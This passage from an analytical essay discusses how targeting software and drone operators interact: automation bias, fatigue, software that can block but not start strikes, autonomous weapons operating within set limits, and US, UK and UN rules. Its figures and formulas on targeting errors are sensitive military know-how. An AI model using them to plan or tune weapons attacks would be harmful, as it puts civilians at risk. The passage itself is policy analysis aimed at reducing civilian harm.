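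### Software searches and people identify

Software can scan the whole frame while an operator decides what each detection is. This compensates for operators' tendency, during a long watch, to search less of the picture and want more evidence before reporting anything. However, operators may neglect the parts of the picture that the software has not marked, or ignore the software if it keeps marking rocks.

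The evidence that software helps operators is mixed. Maven found a person in Somalia whom analysts had missed, but software did not help rested sonar operators find more targets.

An alert that shows a plain box is probably less likely to sway the operator than one that labels the box "fighter". Deza and colleagues built an eye-tracking aid that gave no labels and only advised users whether to keep searching an image or move on to the next.

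### People judge first and then see the software's answer

If operators identify a blurred shape before they see the software's label, the label cannot influence that first judgment. However, judging first does not stop people from deferring to the software afterwards. Holbrook's participants answered before the robot did, but usually changed their answers when it disagreed.

A stricter version would keep the first answer on record and send every disagreement to another reviewer, who would not know which answer came from the software. If the operator and the software are each right 90% of the time and err independently, they will disagree on 180 of every 1,000 cases. The reviewer would never see cases in which a poor picture led both to the same wrong answer.

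This arrangement protects independent judgement but gives tired operators no relief, because they have to judge every case unaided. It suits a Reaper crew with an hour to identify one man, but would not suit an analyst searching a whole district or the pilot of a first-person-view drone with seconds left.

### Software that can stop a strike but never start one

In one version of the earlier roadside example, the man digging really is burying a bomb, and a commander has approved the strike. Before the pilot can fire, a program searches the expected blast area for people, checks the coordinates against maps and lists of protected sites, and compares the live picture with the one the commander saw.

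Suppose a child on a bicycle enters the corner of the frame. The software gives the shape a score of only 0.3 for "person", but its developers have set a low threshold for bystanders, so it holds the weapon's release and shows the shape to the crew and the commander. They can wait until the child has passed, cancel the strike or override the warning.

The program never proposes a target, so its false alarms usually cause delays rather than deaths. It could also help after a weapon is released, because a sensor operator who gets a warning while a laser-guided missile is in the air can sometimes steer it to empty ground. A Ukrainian drone that has lost its radio link could break off the attack by itself if its small computer could recognise a child in video from a fast-moving camera.

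Larry Lewis, who compared drones with crewed aircraft in Afghanistan, and Andrew Ilachinski propose several warnings of this kind in *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm* (2022). Software could alert a crew to civilians moving into the target area, or to changes since planners estimated the collateral damage. It could also warn that the vehicle in the crosshairs may not be the one the crew had been following, and recognise protective symbols such as the red cross. The proposals address ways past strikes went wrong, but they are not trial results.

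Software can make some checks without image recognition. In October 2015 an American gunship attacked a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, and killed 42 people. US Central Command's inquiry found that the hospital was on the no-strike list, but the crew had taken off without it. Headquarters staff received the coordinates shortly before the attack and did not realise they were the hospital's. The inquiry also named fatigue and a high tempo of operations as contributing factors. A program that compared coordinates with the list would have caught the match however tired the staff were. This check is useless when the list is wrong, as the target data for the school in Minab appear to have been.

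Letting the software block a strike has drawbacks. In a hypothetical example, an army proposes 1,000 strikes, 100 of which have a civilian in the blast area. A careful crew notices the civilian in 70 of these and holds fire. The software catches 18 of the 30 cases the crew misses, but it also gives a false warning in 45 of the 900 strikes with no civilian nearby.

| | Crew alone | Software added, crew equally careful | Software added, crew much less careful |
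|---|---|---|---|
| Cases the crew notices | 70 | 70 | 20 |
| Further cases the software catches | – | 18 | 48 |
| Strikes that go ahead with a civilian present | 30 | 12 | 32 |
| Other strikes delayed by a false warning | 0 | 45 | 45 |

With a careful crew, only 18 of the 63 warnings are correct, so the crew may get used to overriding them. The main reason to allow an override is that a delay could be deadly when troops on the ground are under fire, though it matters little when a Reaper can keep circling.

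The last column shows misplaced reassurance. If *m* is the share of cases the crew misses and *s* the share the software catches, both miss

m(1 − s)

of them, provided their errors are independent. Here the software does more harm than good only if the crew comes to miss over 75% of cases instead of 30%. A collapse that large seems unlikely in a crew that is still looking. But fog or trees would hide the child from both, which would shrink the benefit. With the careful crew, the absence of a warning lowers the chance that a civilian is present from 3.2% to 1.4%. The screen should therefore list what the program could and could not see, and not show a green light.

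A block protects bystanders better than it protects people whom the crew has misidentified. If the crew has mistaken a farmer for the approved target, the program treats him as that target and gives no warning. People can also explain away a correct warning, as the crew in Uruzgan did with the reports of children. Sending the warning to the commander as well, and requiring a new approval with a recorded reason, would make this harder, unless the commander shared the crew's belief.

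### More automation when the operator is tired

Software could also take on more work when monitoring shows that the operator needs help. In 2007, Glenn Wilson and Christopher Russell tested software that measured people's brain, heart and eye signals during a simulated drone mission and gave help when the signals suggested overload. People did better with this help than with no help or with help given at random moments.

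Those signals measured workload, but a fatigue monitor would have to work on a quiet night, when an operator may simply be bored. It would also make mistakes. If an operator were too tired to work well in 20 of 100 hours on duty, a monitor that recognised 70% of the tired hours and wrongly flagged 10% of the others would flag 22 hours, eight of them by mistake, and miss six tired hours.

More seriously, this arrangement gives software more to do just when the operator is least fit to supervise it. An army could automate flying, camera pointing and searching, where a person can still correct a mistake, and leave identification to people. The same alarm could call in a rested colleague or require a second reviewer, which would strengthen supervision.

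### A weapon that attacks within set limits

A commander can set an area, a period and a type of target, and let a weapon attack whatever fits. The commander can set these limits when rested, nobody has to stay alert while the weapon searches, and jamming cannot interrupt the decision. But an error in the limits affects every attack, and there may be nobody watching when the situation changes.

How much the limits protect civilians depends on how many civilian objects the weapon encounters. The expected number of wrongful attacks is

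λ × A × T × F

where λ is the number of civilian vehicles that enter each square kilometre per hour, A the area, T the time in hours and F the chance that the software mistakes one for a target. With two vehicles an hour, ten square kilometres, one hour and an F of 0.2%, the result is 0.04, or about one wrongful attack in 25 missions. The same software over 100 square kilometres for a day would make between nine and ten wrongful attacks on each mission. A cap on the number of attacks would limit the damage if F turned out to be much higher than in testing.

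Human Rights Watch (2025) objects that limits become less effective the further ahead they are set. It argues that a person should be in control at the time of the attack, because no one can weigh the harm to civilians against the military advantage before then. This objection is strong against an order that covers a town for a day, but weaker against one that covers an area of sea for an hour, because little may change there in that time.

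The International Committee of the Red Cross would also restrict the type of target. Its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposes a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, and would allow attacks only on objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and military radars. It gives the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a while and then returns to ordinary service. A weapon acting on an old order could attack the bus after it had become civilian again, whereas a tank's military status would not change. These rules would prohibit an autonomous weapon from targeting the man at the roadside.

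### Caseloads, training, test cases and logs

All of these arrangements, except perhaps the last, depend on people having time to check. If a proper check takes 15 minutes, a reviewer who spends six hours of a shift on checks can handle 24 recommendations. An army could make that number a limit and leave any further recommendations in the queue. A commander who wanted more strikes would then have to add reviewers rather than make the existing ones work faster.

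Training should cover the mistakes the current version of the software makes. Knocton's mine-hunting experiment suggests that even knowing the false-alarm rate helps operators. They could practise on snow scenes, steep views and cows labelled "person", and practise again after every update.

Airports already test their screeners by inserting images of weapons into X-rays of real bags. An army could likewise plant wrong recommendations in a reviewer's queue. This would measure what share of mistakes the reviewer catches, and could also raise that share by making mistakes less rare.

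If 10 of 1,000 real recommendations are wrong, a checker with a d′ of 2 who follows the earlier formula for rare targets catches about one of the 10. Planting another 100 wrong recommendations raises the share that are wrong to about one in ten. Under the same formula, the checker then objects more readily and catches between four and five of the 10 real mistakes, but rejects about 18 correct recommendations, up from fewer than one. The checker also has to spend time on the planted cases, and the system would have to withdraw every one of them before anyone could act on it. Reviewers who suspect a test may also take an approval less seriously.

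Planted cases could provide the missing figures on fatigue. To detect a fall in the catch rate from 80% at the start of shifts to 60% at the end, an army would need about 80 cases at each point. It could spread these over many reviewers.

For real cases, a log should record the operator's first answer, the software's score and threshold, the time spent on the check, and how long the operator had been awake and on duty. These entries show how often people and software disagree, but not who was right. To measure error rates, investigators would have to find out who was hit in a random sample of strikes, including those the army recorded as successes.

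### American, British and allied rules

The main American rule is the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, updated in January 2023. It requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, but it does not require a person to approve every attack. A weapon must stay within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or get further input from the operator. Operators must be trained, and their controls must show clearly what the weapon is doing.

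The directive sets no maximum shift length, minimum rest or limit on how many targets one person may review. It governs weapons, so it mostly does not cover software that only recommends targets.

In June 2026, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the 2023 directive within 90 days. Yu (2026), in *US and Russia Led Efforts to Drop 'Human Review Safeguards' from UN*, cites a Washington Post report that no new version had appeared by late September. The 2023 directive was therefore still the published policy, and its replacement was overdue.

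The British Ministry of Defence's 2022 policy, *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. This involvement may be live supervision or limits that a person sets beforehand, so the policy allows autonomous attacks within such limits. Like the American directive, it gives no figure for fatigue or workload.

Britain has been more hesitant about a treaty than some of its allies. *UK stays mute as France, Germany and 40 more states agree*, by the British campaign group Article 36, records that Britain did not join a September 2025 statement calling draft rules ready for negotiation. In February 2026 Britain signed a declaration on responsible military AI, along with Canada, France, Germany, Ukraine and others. Only 35 of the 85 countries present signed, according to Capacity's *US and China snub military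 AI agreement at global summit*. The declaration supports shared principles but is not binding.

### The UN weapons talks

Countries have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, where decisions need consensus. Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* reports that in 2023 their expert group recommended limiting the types of target and the duration and scope of operations, and training operators.

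The group's next draft, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), dealt with operators' behaviour more directly by including measures to prevent and reduce automation bias. Stop Killer Robots' *Box IV* (2026), a campaign's statement on that part of the draft, argued that the measures should be legal requirements. By August 2026 the draft also called for testing in realistic and variable conditions and contained four specific measures for human judgement and control, which the ICRC urged states to keep.

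According to Yu, American and Russian diplomats rewrote the text in the last 15 hours of the final session and removed much of this. They cut the requirement that weapons be "predictable and reliable" and a rule that a person must review targets selected by AI before an attack. Hurried or exhausted reviewers perform this kind of check badly, but the rule did not specify how much time or rest they should have.

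The group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September. Its chair told a preparatory meeting that the report requires control and human judgement and lists ways to reduce risk throughout a weapon's life (United Nations, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*). His summary does not mention automation bias or limits on fatigue or workload. The day before the adoption, Armenia's delegate had welcomed the draft's safeguards on "reliability and bias" (United Nations, *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies*, 2026).

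The report helps to settle which weapons the talks are about. In a United Nations transcript, the chair explains that the definition depends on what a weapon can do, not on what its designers intended. A weapon counts as autonomous if the people planning an attack name only a category of target, such as armoured vehicles, and the weapon selects which objects to attack. On this reading, a drone told to destroy any armoured vehicle in an area meets the definition, but a drone swarm sent after one known tank formation may not, because the planners have already chosen a specific group of targets.

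Turkey accepted the text on the understanding that it does not require constant, direct human control in every phase of a weapon's use. Russia told the preparatory meeting that each state should choose its own methods of control. An operator's duties could therefore differ greatly between two armies that both accept the text. Human Rights Watch nevertheless considered it a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty (*UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing*, 2026).

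Løvold (2026) writes in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* that a clear majority had backed a plan to negotiate a binding agreement by 2028, but Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate". On 21 November the review conference decided instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", without settling whether it would be binding. Either Russia or the United States can veto the result.
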